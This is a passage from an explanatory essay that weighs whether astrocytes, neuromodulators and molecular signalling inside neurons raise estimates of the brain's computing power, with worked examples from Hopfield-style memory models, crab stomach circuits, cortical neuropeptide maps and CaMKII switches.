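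| Neurons (N) | Memories, classical Hopfield | Memories, fourth power (K) | Links needed per branch (K/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 7,200 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 4.8 million | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 540 | 3.6 billion | 360,000 |

(If the classical network may make a few errors, it can hold about 0.14N memories, or 140 with 1,000 neurons. That barely changes the comparison.)

The middle row is the most relevant to a single astrocyte, because a thousand neurons that all connect to one another have a million synapses, and Kozachkov and colleagues say that one astrocyte can contact more than a million. In the model, adding the astrocyte raises the capacity from 72 memories to 4.8 million.

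The paper measures efficiency as memories per "compute unit", where each neuron, synapse and astrocyte branch counts as one unit. With 1,000 neurons there are about two million units and 2.4 memories per unit, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But the measure doesn't count the links between branches, which store the memories. The simple storage rule links every branch to every other, which takes a million links per branch and a trillion in the whole cell. The network then holds 4.8 billion bits in a trillion links, or about 0.005 bits per link. The Hopfield network holds 72,000 bits in a million synaptic weights, or about 0.07 bits per weight. Many of the trillion links have identical strengths, but even if only the distinct values are counted, the astrocyte network doesn't store more bits per value than the Hopfield network. Its larger capacity comes from having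 far more links.

So the theory depends on whether those places exist. Biologists have measured the outer parts of the loop, showing that astrocytes touch very many synapses, respond to transmitter and can release substances of their own. Nobody has measured r, the number of separately adjustable links that each branch has to other branches. Calcium signals in the finest branches usually stay where they start, which suggests that r is small. However, *Glial Patchwork* describes gap junctions that join branches of the same astrocyte, though these may mainly help to organise the cell's membrane and internal scaffolding. Kozachkov and colleagues accept that if the branches are isolated from one another, the number of memories grows only in proportion to N, which removes the advantage over a Hopfield network. The model also requires the links to acquire the right strengths during learning and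 keep them for as long as a memory lasts, but there is no direct evidence that they do either.

Some of the other assumptions look less serious. The proof requires the synapses between two neurons to be equally strong in both directions, which is unrealistic, so the team trained a version without this symmetry. It learned to fill in small photographs with about 40% of the pixels hidden. The capacity formula assumes that each neuron is on in half of the memories, but real memories would not be so evenly balanced. *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) finds that an imbalance changes the capacity, but that controlling the network's average activity can restore the original scaling. For patterns in which few neurons are active, *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) finds that higher-order interactions still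 raise capacity greatly. The simulations don't test the scaling, and in the one that used the simple storage rule, the network held 25 images.

Speed is harder to assess. The locations of the valleys don't depend on how fast each part responds, so the capacity result holds even if astrocytes are slow. But the network can't settle until the astrocyte does, and a calcium signal that takes several seconds is too slow to help recognise a face in half a second. Only the fastest local signals could contribute to recall that fast.

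If the brain needs a dense memory, it could also get the same capacity from neurons alone. Krotov and Hopfield had already built a dense memory from ordinary two-neuron synapses by adding a layer of hidden neurons, although the number of memories per neuron stays constant as that network grows. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a design whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons.

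Kozachkov and colleagues make the falsifiable prediction that preventing calcium from diffusing inside astrocytes should severely impair recall. Testing it would require blocking calcium movement between an astrocyte's branches while leaving the rest of the cell intact. In 2025, *On astrocyte-neuron interactions* described tools for manipulating separate parts of an astrocyte as still to be developed. In MIT's *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain's huge storage capacity*, Kozachkov said it is still unknown "precisely what kind of computations the astrocytes can do" with what they sense.

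### Selecting a memory

Astrocytes might instead help the brain select among memories that the synapses already hold. In *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, Vivet and Arenas (2026) give each memory in a Hopfield network a gain, a number that scales that memory's contribution to the synaptic weights. The gains always add up to one. When a memory matches the neurons' current activity, its gain rises at the expense of the others, which improves the match further. A "temperature" setting controls how sharply the network favours the best match.

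When the network settles, each memory's share of the gain follows the softmax formula:

share of memory m = exp(match of m ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all memories

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use this formula in self-attention, the operation that sets how much weight to give each earlier word. Kozachkov and colleagues had similarly found that their network settles into an approximation of self-attention if every link in their astrocyte has the same strength.

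In Vivet and Arenas's simulations, the new model recalled memories more accurately than a Hopfield network or Kozachkov and colleagues' model when there were many memories to confuse. The networks were tiny, with 20 neurons in the comparison and 30 in the other tests.

The biological support is thin. Vivet and Arenas cite evidence that astrocyte calcium can change how readily a neuron releases transmitter, but note that scientists still debate how much this happens under ordinary conditions. They describe the gain as a summary of several mechanisms, not a directly measurable quantity, and the fixed total as a modeling device. Each synapse also takes part in many memories, and its strength is the sum of their contributions. To amplify one memory, an astrocyte would have to scale only that memory's share of each synapse's strength, and the model doesn't explain how the astrocyte could distinguish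 that share from the others.

Timing is a problem here too, because real neurons are much faster than real astrocytes. When the simulated neurons were also much faster than the astrocytes, the network settled on a memory before the gains had time to change, and the gains then reinforced the wrong one.

### Supplying context

A slow signal is less of a handicap when it tracks something that changes slowly. Murphy-Royal, Ching and Papouin call their proposal contextual guidance. An earlier version of their paper, *Contextual guidance*, describes astrocytes as gates that decode several features of the surroundings and adjust neural circuits to suit the current state. For example, an astrocyte might combine local activity with a chemical signal of alertness and make the same circuit respond differently in a dangerous place than in a safe one. Neurons still handle fast perception and action.

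This framework organises many findings, but unlike the memory theory, it doesn't specify a calculation. Two of the researchers who proposed it have since helped turn it into models. Gong, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2024), in *Astrocytes as a mechanism for contextually-guided network dynamics and function*, studied feedback loops between neurons and astrocytes that run at different speeds. Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues (2026), in *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation*, then trained such a network on a task with hidden rules.

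In each trial of this task, the network receives a point on a circle as input, stores it through a delay and reaches for a target. One of four rules determines which target is correct, and the rule can change without warning after 3 to 25 trials. The only clue is the reward, which follows a correct choice 90% of the time in the easiest version and 48% in the hardest. A missing reward may therefore be due to a rule change or to chance.

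A fast network, representing neurons, performs the task. A slow network, representing astrocytes, updates once per trial using its last choice of rule and whether a reward followed. It then selects one of four signals, each of which scales the fast network's connections differently. The slow network's state stays in one region while rewards keep coming and drifts towards another when they stop. The rule switches once the state crosses the boundary between them. Engineers call a system that combines gradual drift with sudden switching a hybrid automaton. Across 100 trained networks, less reliable rewards slowed the drift, so the networks switched rules only after more failures.

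This resembles the zebrafish experiment that Marblestone pointed to, in which glia accumulated evidence that the animal's efforts were failing. The model also matches several anatomical facts. It has one astrocyte for every three neurons, and the counts Carlsmith uses imply one for every 2.5 to 5. Real astrocytes connect mainly to their neighbours, and the network learned about equally well when Vedovati and colleagues allowed only such local links. Average reward stayed high with up to 90% of the links removed.

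Other parts of the model are suppositions. Nobody has shown that astrocytes select one of a few distinct signals, or that they scale whole sets of synapses in the way the model requires. The slow network also consists of standard artificial units, and nothing in its equations is specific to glia. A single network of the same size, without separate fast and slow parts, had difficulty learning the task. This is good evidence that separating the timescales helps, but slow neurons or neuromodulators could fill the same role.

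### Guiding learning

O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte Biocomputing*, suggest that astrocytes might help the brain learn. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. Neuroscientists have found no convincing mechanism for this in the brain. A simpler method changes the weights slightly, checks whether the overall error falls, and adjusts them accordingly. But this is very slow if the changes are random, because a random change to hundreds of thousands of weights mostly does nothing useful.

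An astrocyte that senses thousands of synapses might help identify better changes to try at them. O'Neill and colleagues describe an algorithm in which a separate "astrocyte" network estimates how the error depends on each neuron. At each synapse, the algorithm tries a change equal to the estimate for the receiving neuron multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron. A variant that adjusts the weights directly trained an image-recognition network with 550,000 parameters to the same accuracy as the standard method.

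That result is weaker evidence about astrocytes than it sounds, because the test used backpropagation to estimate the changes that the astrocytes were supposed to suggest. It shows that good estimates speed up learning, which is hardly in doubt, but not how an astrocyte could produce them. The algorithm requires astrocytes to combine signals from their many synapses, and to strengthen some synapses while weakening others. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how astrocytes do the first, or whether a single astrocyte can do the second.

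Their other example, rhythmic sharing, is based on slow rhythms that researchers have observed in astrocytes' calcium and in actin, a protein in the cells' internal scaffolding. Kang and Losert added similar rhythms to a reservoir computer, a type of network that predicts how a system will behave but tends to lose what it learned about one pattern when it encounters another. The rhythms synchronize different groups of units for different patterns, so the network can retain both. The idea that rhythms in real astrocytes sort synapses into groups like this is a guess.

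O'Neill and colleagues also report F1 scores for a method that uses rhythmic sharing to detect when a stream of data changes character. An F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Without rhythmic sharing | With rhythmic sharing | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA C-MAPSS (simulated jet engines) | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.956 |
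| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.318 | 0.694 | 0.377 |

Adding the rhythms improved results on all three datasets and beat the best earlier result on two, by a wide margin on the last. On the jet-engine data, an existing method without them was still clearly better. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that astrocyte-derived algorithms significantly outperform those based only on neurons, but these results don't support so strong a claim. Even beating the best earlier result on all three datasets would have shown only that slow rhythms are useful in engineering, since an engineer can add them to a network whether or not astrocytes use them to compute.

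## The case that neuromodulators decide what a circuit does

The evidence that neuromodulators can switch a circuit from one job to another is much more direct than the evidence for astrocytes, because biologists have added and removed these chemicals in small circuits where they can identify every neuron. Eve Marder, who studies crabs and lobsters, argues in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that a connectome, the map of which neurons connect through synapses, is only a minimal structure, and that the chemicals around the neurons determine which working circuits form within it. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm *C. elegans*, likewise argues in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that modulators change which neurons make up a circuit and how active they are.

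One example is ADL, a sensory neuron in the worm that responds to a pheromone. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions with a hub neuron encourage the worm to gather with others. A neuropeptide receptor can silence the hub and leave the chemical synapses working. The wiring diagram therefore allows two opposite behaviours, and nobody could tell from the diagram alone which to expect.

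Marder also considers the wiring essential. In *Understanding Brains* (2015), she calls a connectivity diagram "absolutely necessary" for understanding a circuit. In the early 1980s, she and Judith Eisen found that their recordings from three types of lobster neuron were consistent with nine different circuits. They had to use light to disable neurons one or two at a time to find out which circuit was real.

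### How a modulator changes a neuron's response

A neuron makes neuropeptides by cutting up a longer protein and packs the pieces into small sacs, which release them when activity raises the calcium inside the cell. Smith, Sümbül and colleagues (2019) explain in *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* that the released peptides can last for minutes, long enough to diffuse to a matching metabotropic receptor on another cell.

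Most of these receptors either raise or lower the amount of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell, or strengthen the cell's calcium signals. These changes affect enzymes that attach phosphate groups to ion channels and to proteins at synapses. The altered channels make the neuron more or less responsive to its inputs, and the altered synaptic proteins can change how likely a spike is to release transmitter.

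A simple model summarises the change in responsiveness with one number, the gain g:

firing rate = g × (input − threshold)

The firing rate is zero if the input is below the threshold. Doubling g makes the neuron's input-output curve twice as steep, and changing the threshold moves the curve sideways. Some modulators have more complicated effects, such as switching a neuron from steady firing to bursts.

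Even a change in gain can transform what a circuit does. Suppose that neurons A and B inhibit each other. Each has a threshold of zero and receives a steady input of 12, minus the other's firing rate:

A = g × (12 − B)

B = g × (12 − A)

With a gain of 0.5, both neurons settle at 4 spikes per second, since 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 4. If A's rate rises by 1, B's falls by 0.5, which raises A's by only 0.25, so the disturbance dies away.

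With a gain of 2, the neurons could in principle balance at 8 spikes per second each. But if A now rises by 1, B falls by 2, which raises A by 4, and the difference keeps growing until A fires at 24 and B is silent. If B had started slightly ahead, B would have ended up active and A silent. The circuit used to share activity equally, and now it stores a memory of which neuron was ahead by keeping that one active and the other silent. If the active neuron's firing also weakens after a while, the neurons take turns and produce a rhythm. Both changes in behavior happen with the same wiring and synaptic strengths.

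In the 1990s, Marder's laboratory built such a pair from living neurons. The team took two stomach neurons that don't normally connect and used a computer to inject the currents that inhibitory synapses between them would have produced. The neurons took turns firing. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the size of one current in the neurons' own membranes greatly altered how fast they alternated.

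### The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters

Those neurons came from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 25 to 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. According to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, its circuits work in a dish of salt water much as they do in the living animal. The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm drives chewing, and the faster pyloric rhythm drives the pumping and filtering of chewed food.

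The pyloric rhythm has three steps. A pacemaker group of one AB neuron and two PD neurons, joined by electrical synapses, fires a burst of spikes that inhibits the other neurons. When the inhibition wears off, the LP neuron rebounds and fires its own burst, followed by the PY neurons. Then the pacemaker fires again.

Modulators can affect every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. Harris-Warrick's *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* explains that they produce different rhythms from the same network partly by changing which cells are active and partly by changing the synapses. Some peptides can start the chewing rhythm, and drugs that activate acetylcholine's metabotropic receptors can start both rhythms. In crabs, many of the motor neurons can switch from firing in time with one rhythm to firing in time with the other.

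Modulation can even change the boundaries between circuits. Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder (1990), in *Neuropeptide fusion of two motor-pattern generator circuits*, reported that a neuropeptide merged two rhythm-generating circuits. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991), in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks*, described a new circuit made of neurons that had belonged to separate networks.

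Removing the modulators affects the pyloric rhythm less than many biologists believed. Most of the modulators reach the isolated ganglion through a single nerve, which researchers can cut or block. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) did this in 115 crab preparations. Within 30 minutes, the average rhythm slowed from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second, but it stopped in only nine preparations. Earlier papers had tended to illustrate circuits that had nearly stopped, because the effects of adding a modulator are easiest to see in them, and this gave the impression that the rhythm usually stops.

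The timing within each cycle also became less reliable. In intact preparations, the LP neuron started firing at about the same fraction of the cycle whether the rhythm was fast or slow. Once the nerve no longer carried signals, that fraction depended strongly on speed, with a correlation of 0.83, up from 0.06. Hamood and colleagues followed 19 of the preparations for several days and found no general recovery, although earlier studies had reported one. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* later examined 141 preparations without these inputs and found that about 30% of the recorded activity fell outside the regular rhythm, though the effects varied a lot between animals.

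The chewing rhythm depends much more on modulators than the pyloric rhythm does. When an earlier researcher blocked the same nerve in a spiny lobster, the chewing rhythm stopped within minutes. Modulators therefore seem to determine whether the chewing circuit operates at all, but mostly adjust the speed, timing and reliability of the pyloric one. Even this may overstate their role, because neurons often release modulators together with ordinary fast transmitters, and blocking the nerve removes both.

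### Different circuits with similar rhythms

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested whether the pyloric circuit needs very precise settings to work, as one might expect if modulators keep changing its neurons and synapses. They used a simplified computer model with three neurons, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and PY, and seven synapses between them.

They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gave 150 combinations of neurons. The versions differed in their membrane conductances, or how easily current flows through each type of ion channel. Four of the synapses could each have one of five strengths and the other three one of six, which gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. The team simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

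| Result | Circuits | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire in the right order, with the basic pyloric timing | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features also fall within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 realistic circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength the team tried, from absent to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron near its most inhibited voltage. The seventh, from LP to PY, nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons sometimes produced completely different rhythms.

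This result supports Marder's view that synaptic strengths alone don't determine what a circuit does. But it also suggests that a simulation could reproduce the rhythm without copying every biological value exactly, which would support a low estimate of the brain's computing power. Prinz and colleagues note, however, that fewer circuits might qualify if they also had to respond properly to a variety of modulators.

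A model can show that such variety is possible, but not that real animals have it. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models in *Models wagging the dog* to challenge the conclusion that real circuits vary this widely. The modeling result has held up fairly well. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range in model circuits with very similar rhythms.

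Recent work also suggests that the neurons' own properties matter more to this rhythm than the synapses do. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, all 100 versions of the pyloric model tolerated random changes to their synapses better than random changes to their membrane conductances. This fits the idea that modulators can be powerful without acting on synapses. However, the test changed 27 membrane conductances at once but only seven synaptic ones, which could account for part of the difference.

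If circuits differ so much between animals, it is less clear how the same modulator could affect them all reliably. Animals may solve this by using several modulators at once. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that moderate doses of modulators applied together made the pyloric rhythms of different crabs more alike.

### Neuropeptides in the cortex

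Modulators reconfigure circuits in vertebrates too, not just in the crab's stomach. Around dawn, cells in the retina release dopamine, which helps switch the retina from night to day vision by closing gap junctions along the path from the rods, the light sensors that serve night vision. Modulators can also work indirectly, as when noradrenaline acts on neurons through astrocytes.

For the cortex, the evidence is mostly about which chemicals neurons are equipped to use. Smith and colleagues analysed RNA, the working copies of active genes, from 22,439 neurons in a visual and a motor area of the mouse cortex. They looked at 18 genes for neuropeptides and 29 for the receptors that detect them. At least 97% of the neurons had RNA from one or more of the neuropeptide genes, and 98% had RNA from one or more of the receptor genes. The top four of nearly 22,000 genes, ranked by how active each was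 in the cells that used it most, were neuropeptide genes.

The peptides and receptors form 37 matching pairs, each of which could form its own signaling network in the cortex. Together, these networks could link almost every type of neuron to almost every other. The pattern was very similar in the two areas, even though they have very different functions. A 2025 review, *Expanding our understanding of (mal)adapted stress physiology in psychiatric disorders*, describes similar single-cell maps of peptide genes in the human cortex, and Ripoll-Sánchez et al. found a dense peptide network in the worm.

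These findings complicate Zador's argument that a global signal needs very little information. A peptide may reach every cell nearby, but only cells with the right receptor respond, and different receptors can have opposite effects. Neuron types differ so much in their mix of peptides and receptors that the 47 genes were enough to assign 62% of neurons to their exact type out of 115. A single peptide release could therefore affect each type differently.

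That is still a small number of effects compared with the number of synapses. If each of the 115 neuron types responded in its own way to each of the 37 networks, a model would need 37 × 115 = 4,255 response settings, which neurons of the same type could share. It would need many more if neurons of the same type responded differently, and it would also have to track how much of each peptide was present in each place.

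The 37 networks are predictions from RNA, which shows that a neuron is probably making a peptide or receptor, but not when it releases the peptide, how far the peptide travels or what it does on arrival. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these uncertainties are substantial and that physiological results on peptides in the cortex are surprisingly rare. Researchers have linked such networks to behaviour more directly in flies. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) traced the neurons that respond to the chemicals controlling how a developing fly sheds its old outer covering. These neurons formed the layers of the network that runs the shedding sequence.

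### Small signals in artificial networks

Researchers can measure exactly how large a modulating signal has to be to change what an artificial network does. In the model by Vedovati and colleagues, one of four signals was enough to make the fast network follow a different rule. The same approach works in much larger networks. A layer of 1,000 units that all connect to one another has a million weights but only 1,000 gains, so changing every gain takes a thousandth as many numbers as changing every weight.

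In 2022, Liu, Tam and colleagues adapted T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to new tasks by scaling the signals inside each layer. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a separate set of multipliers for each task. Each set contained about a million numbers, or 0.01% of the size of the model. With these multipliers, T0 scored 72.4% on a group of language tasks. GPT-3, which is 16 times larger and received examples of each task in its prompt instead, scored 66.6%. One copy of T0 could also handle several tasks at once by applying a different set of multipliers to each input.

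Both sides can cite this result. A fixed network can do very different things under different modulation, as Marder and Bargmann say of real circuits, and the modulation adds almost nothing to the computing required, as Zador and Carlsmith expect. However, T0's multipliers were much more precise than a chemical diffusing through tissue, because training adjusted each of the million separately. A brain could get a similar effect from a few chemicals only if the receptors on its neurons already held a suitable pattern of responses for the chemicals to select.

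### Marder's reply on speed and reach

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020*, Carlsmith asked Marder whether neuromodulation would take little computation to model because it is slow. She replied that this depends on how accurate the model has to be. One can set the circuit to a new state, as if a modulator had just arrived, and then simulate only the fast activity, but she is confident that the brain doesn't work that way.

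Marder's main objection is that fast and slow processes affect each other. A modulator might take 200 milliseconds to alter a neuron's channels, which changes its spikes, and the spikes may affect processes that last minutes or hours. Treating the slow processes as fixed works only while the network is stationary, and Marder says it never really is. Daur, Nadim and Bucher also conclude in *The complexity of small circuits* (2016) that processes at different speeds interact in the stomatogastric system. Their support isn't fully independent, because Bucher worked with Marder on the 20 million model circuits.

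Marder thinks the habit of separating timescales comes partly from practical limits. Experimenters have to choose between watching a circuit for two hours and watching it for two weeks, and older computers couldn't simulate long periods in the tiny time steps that spikes require. She also worries that simplified models lose the gradual transitions between states. An animal has to speed up from a walk to a run without falling over, but a model that reduces a neuron's eight types of channel to three may change its behaviour abruptly where the real neuron would change smoothly.

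Marder also had a reservation about treating a modulator as a single broadcast number. A modulator spreads further when neurons release more of it, so a model has to represent its concentration as well as its presence. The crab's stomach circuit has about thirty modulators for its roughly thirty neurons, and she considers it an open question why the circuit needs thirty rather than three.

Her reply is a strong objection to a model that switches between a few fixed states, but a weaker one to a low estimate of computing power, because a simulation can include the slow processes and let them interact with the fast ones. It might update the spikes every millisecond and the modulators every tenth of a second, with each using the latest values of the other. The extra computation would then depend mainly on how many slow variables each neuron needs. Marder didn't offer a number, and Open Philanthropy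 notes that she doesn't think about biology in terms of a neuron's computing power.

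## The case that molecules inside cells do much of the computing

The number of slow variables needed to model a neuron depends partly on the chemistry inside it. Some researchers hold that this chemistry itself processes information. Proteins detect, combine and record signals. The clearest examples come from cells that have no synapses.

### Circuits made of proteins

In *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, Bray (1995) argues that many proteins exist mainly to pass on and process information. An enzyme's input is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and its output is how fast it makes its product. Other molecules can attach to a protein and change how active it is. A protein that works only when two sites both carry phosphate groups acts like an AND gate, a computer component that responds only if both its inputs are on. If a phosphate at either site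 is enough, the protein acts like an OR gate.

Bacteria use a circuit of proteins to find food. When receptors on the surface detect an attractive chemical, they alter how fast an enzyme inside the cell passes phosphate groups to a small protein. This protein drifts to the motor that turns the bacterium's tail and changes the motor's direction of rotation. This takes less than a tenth of a second. Over several seconds, other enzymes add or remove up to four methyl groups on each receptor, which cancels the effect of a steady concentration. The bacterium therefore responds to changes in concentration over the last few seconds, which requires a short memory.

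Random changes can tune a circuit like this. Bray and a colleague simulated two initially identical receptors acting on one target protein. They made random changes to the reaction rates and kept those that brought the output closer to a peak at a chosen concentration. The simulation always arrived at the same design, in which a sensitive receptor added phosphate to the target and a less sensitive one bound the target at high concentrations, making it unavailable.

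In *Emergent properties of networks of biological signaling pathways* (1999), Bhalla and Iyengar linked computer models of several signaling pathways, using reaction rates from experiments. The combined networks could integrate signals over different timescales and respond differently to brief and long inputs. Some feedback loops also stayed active after the input stopped, so Bhalla and Iyengar suggested that cells might store learned behaviour in these reactions.

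### How an enzyme can act as a switch

The enzyme CaMKII, which is abundant at synapses, is a leading candidate for such a loop. Calcium activates it with the help of another protein. Active CaMKII attaches phosphate groups to many proteins, including other copies of itself, and enough phosphate keeps it active after the calcium has gone. Enzymes called phosphatases remove the phosphate and turn CaMKII off.

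Let x be the fraction of a synapse's CaMKII that is active. A toy model, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, is

dx/dt = 6.25x²(1 − x) − x + c(1 − x)

where time is in minutes. The first term is the feedback, in which active copies activate inactive ones. It contains x² because the model assumes that two active copies must act together. The second term is the work of the phosphatases, and the third is the effect of calcium, with c equal to zero at rest. Without calcium, the first two terms compete as follows.

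| Active fraction (x) | Activation per minute | Deactivation per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Falls to 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Balanced, but the slightest push sends it up or down |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Rises to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Stays at 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.90 | Falls to 0.8 |

The enzyme has two stable states, 0 and 0.8, with a threshold at 0.2, so it can store one bit. Because active copies also activate newly made ones, the memory can outlast the molecules that first held it. The cell could erase the bit by speeding up the phosphatases by more than about 56%, which would eliminate the upper state.

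The same reactions can measure time. If a pulse of calcium sets c to 0.5, x takes about 29 seconds to climb from 0 to the threshold. The switch turns on only if the pulse lasts longer than that, and x falls back toward 0 after a shorter one, so the circuit distinguishes brief signals from sustained ones. Without the feedback term, activity would halve every 42 seconds after the pulse, and its level would show roughly how long ago the pulse ended.

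It is uncertain whether CaMKII works this way at synapses. Synapses often change strength by degrees, which a single two-state switch can't explain. In detailed models, CaMKII also takes minutes to days to settle into its active state, while synapses can start to change much sooner.

The toy switch needs little computation. Updating x takes eight additions, subtractions and multiplications in total, and one update per second is plenty for a process that takes minutes. The baseline range allows each synapse between 0.1 and 100 operations per second. One switch per synapse would fit within most of that range, but a hundred separate switches at every synapse would need 800 operations per second each synapse, which exceeds it.

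### Thagard's count

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) uses the number of proteins in the brain to challenge forecasts of when computers would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Thagard replies that a typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, each of which might count as a processor. He multiplies this by 100 billion neurons and gets 10^17 processors. He then supposes that a neuron that releases hormones can influence a million others, and arrives at 10^23 calculations per second, a million times the top of the baseline range.

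The arithmetic contains a slip. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, so the same reasoning should have led to 10^26. More seriously, Thagard gives no rate. Multiplying processors by connections gives a number of connections, which equals the number of calculations per second only if each connection does one calculation per second. The calculation also assigns a million connections to every protein, although that figure is for a whole neuron.

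Thagard acknowledges that counting each protein as a processor may not be legitimate, and says that models at many levels of detail are useful. He argues more broadly that brain chemistry shapes emotion, which shapes decisions. He cites patients with damage to the links between emotional and reasoning areas, who make bad decisions even though their verbal and mathematical abilities are intact. This evidence supports the view that chemistry matters to thought, but it gives little indication of how many of a neuron's billion proteins take part.

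### From reacting to computing

A typical cell anywhere in the body has about a billion proteins, so 100 billion liver cells would contain as many of Thagard's processors as the brain's neurons do. Thagard says he doesn't mean to credit the liver with mental properties, and that the brain differs because its cells interact in special ways, but this difference is a reason to count the interactions instead of the proteins.

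We learn very little just from calling a reaction a computation. The philosopher Shagrir argues that everything can be seen as a computer, and that whether something is one depends on perspective. Bray did more than most to promote the comparison, but considers it inappropriate for the many proteins that build structures, produce movement or break down waste. A useful test is whether a protein's state carries information needed for the task, and whether a simpler calculation could replace it.

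Some proteins, such as ion channels, pass the first part of this test but are already in the synapse count. Bray notes that ion channels can change state in less than 50 microseconds. Together they produce the voltage changes and spikes that the baseline range covers. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations summarise all the channels of a neuron with about a million operations per second, so adding operations for each channel separately would count the same work twice.

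Other proteins can share a calculation. According to Thagard, a cell's billion proteins come in about 10,000 kinds, or an average of 100,000 copies of each. Bhalla and Iyengar's model doesn't follow individual copies. For a growth factor that binds to a receptor, it uses an equation of this form:

change in free growth factor = −k₁ × free growth factor × free receptor + k₂ × bound pairs

This takes a few operations per update, whether there are a hundred molecules or a million.

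Pooling molecules simplifies a model much less if their location matters. The baseline figures imply 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. If each synapse needed its own concentration for all 10,000 kinds of protein, a model would have 10 million to 100 million variables per neuron. A single protein can also exist in many forms. Bray's example is glycogen synthase, which has at least ten sites where phosphate can attach, and so at least 1,024 possible combinations. Nobody knows how many of these differences affect what a neuron does.

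The useful number may be far below a billion. Carlsmith cites a 2014 paper in which Bhalla estimates chemical computation at about a million "computations per second" per neuron. That is a thousandth of the figure for one calculation per protein per second, and about the same as what the Hodgkin-Huxley equations require. But a chemical computation may take several floating-point operations, so the estimate isn't strictly comparable with the Hodgkin-Huxley figure.

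Simulating every reaction in a cell, like simulating a boiling kettle, could take an enormous amount of computation even if the cell itself did little useful computing.

### Learning at synapses

The importance of chemistry inside cells is clearest in synaptic plasticity, in which synapses change strength with experience. Plasticity often begins with the NMDA receptor, a protein whose channel opens only if glutamate has arrived and the receiving cell's voltage has already risen. The receptor is thus an AND gate that detects when both neurons have been active. Calcium then enters and activates CaMKII and other enzymes, which can lead the cell to add receptors, strengthening the synapse.

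A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, reduces this whole chain to one line:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity

That is two multiplications and an addition. A chemical reward signal, such as dopamine, can enter as one more multiplication. The rule leaves out nearly all the molecules but keeps much of their effect. Timing still matters, however. Bhalla notes that some forms of plasticity depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, even though many of the reactions that follow take seconds.

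Lahiri and Ganguli argued in 2013 that a single number is not enough to describe a synapse, because synapses that simple lose memories too quickly. As *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes, they wanted theorists to treat a synapse as a system with many internal states, and they derived an upper limit on how long such a synapse can hold a memory.

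### Why simple synapses forget

Suppose that each synapse is either weak or strong, and that each new memory resets a random fraction q of the synapses that it would like to change. A synapse that stores part of an old memory then has a chance q of losing it every time a new memory arrives. With N synapses, the strength of a memory compared with the random noise from all the others is roughly

strength after t new memories = q√N × (1 − q)^t

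The memory becomes undetectable when this falls to about 1. For a million synapses, the results are as follows.

| Fraction reset by each memory | Strength when new | New memories before it fades |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 9 |
| 1% | 10 | About 230 |
| 0.27% | 2.7 | About 370 |

Synapses that change easily record memories strongly but lose them almost at once, while synapses that resist change keep memories longer but record them very weakly. The lifetime in the last row is close to the best possible, which grows only with the square root of the number of synapses. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, explain that well-known models from the 1980s avoided this problem only because they had no limit on synaptic strength.

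### How hidden variables protect old memories

Benna and Fusi's solution is to give each synapse a chain of variables that change at different speeds. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight, and learning pours liquid in or takes it out. The other levels are hidden, and each might represent a different chemical process. The level uₖ in beaker k obeys

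Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

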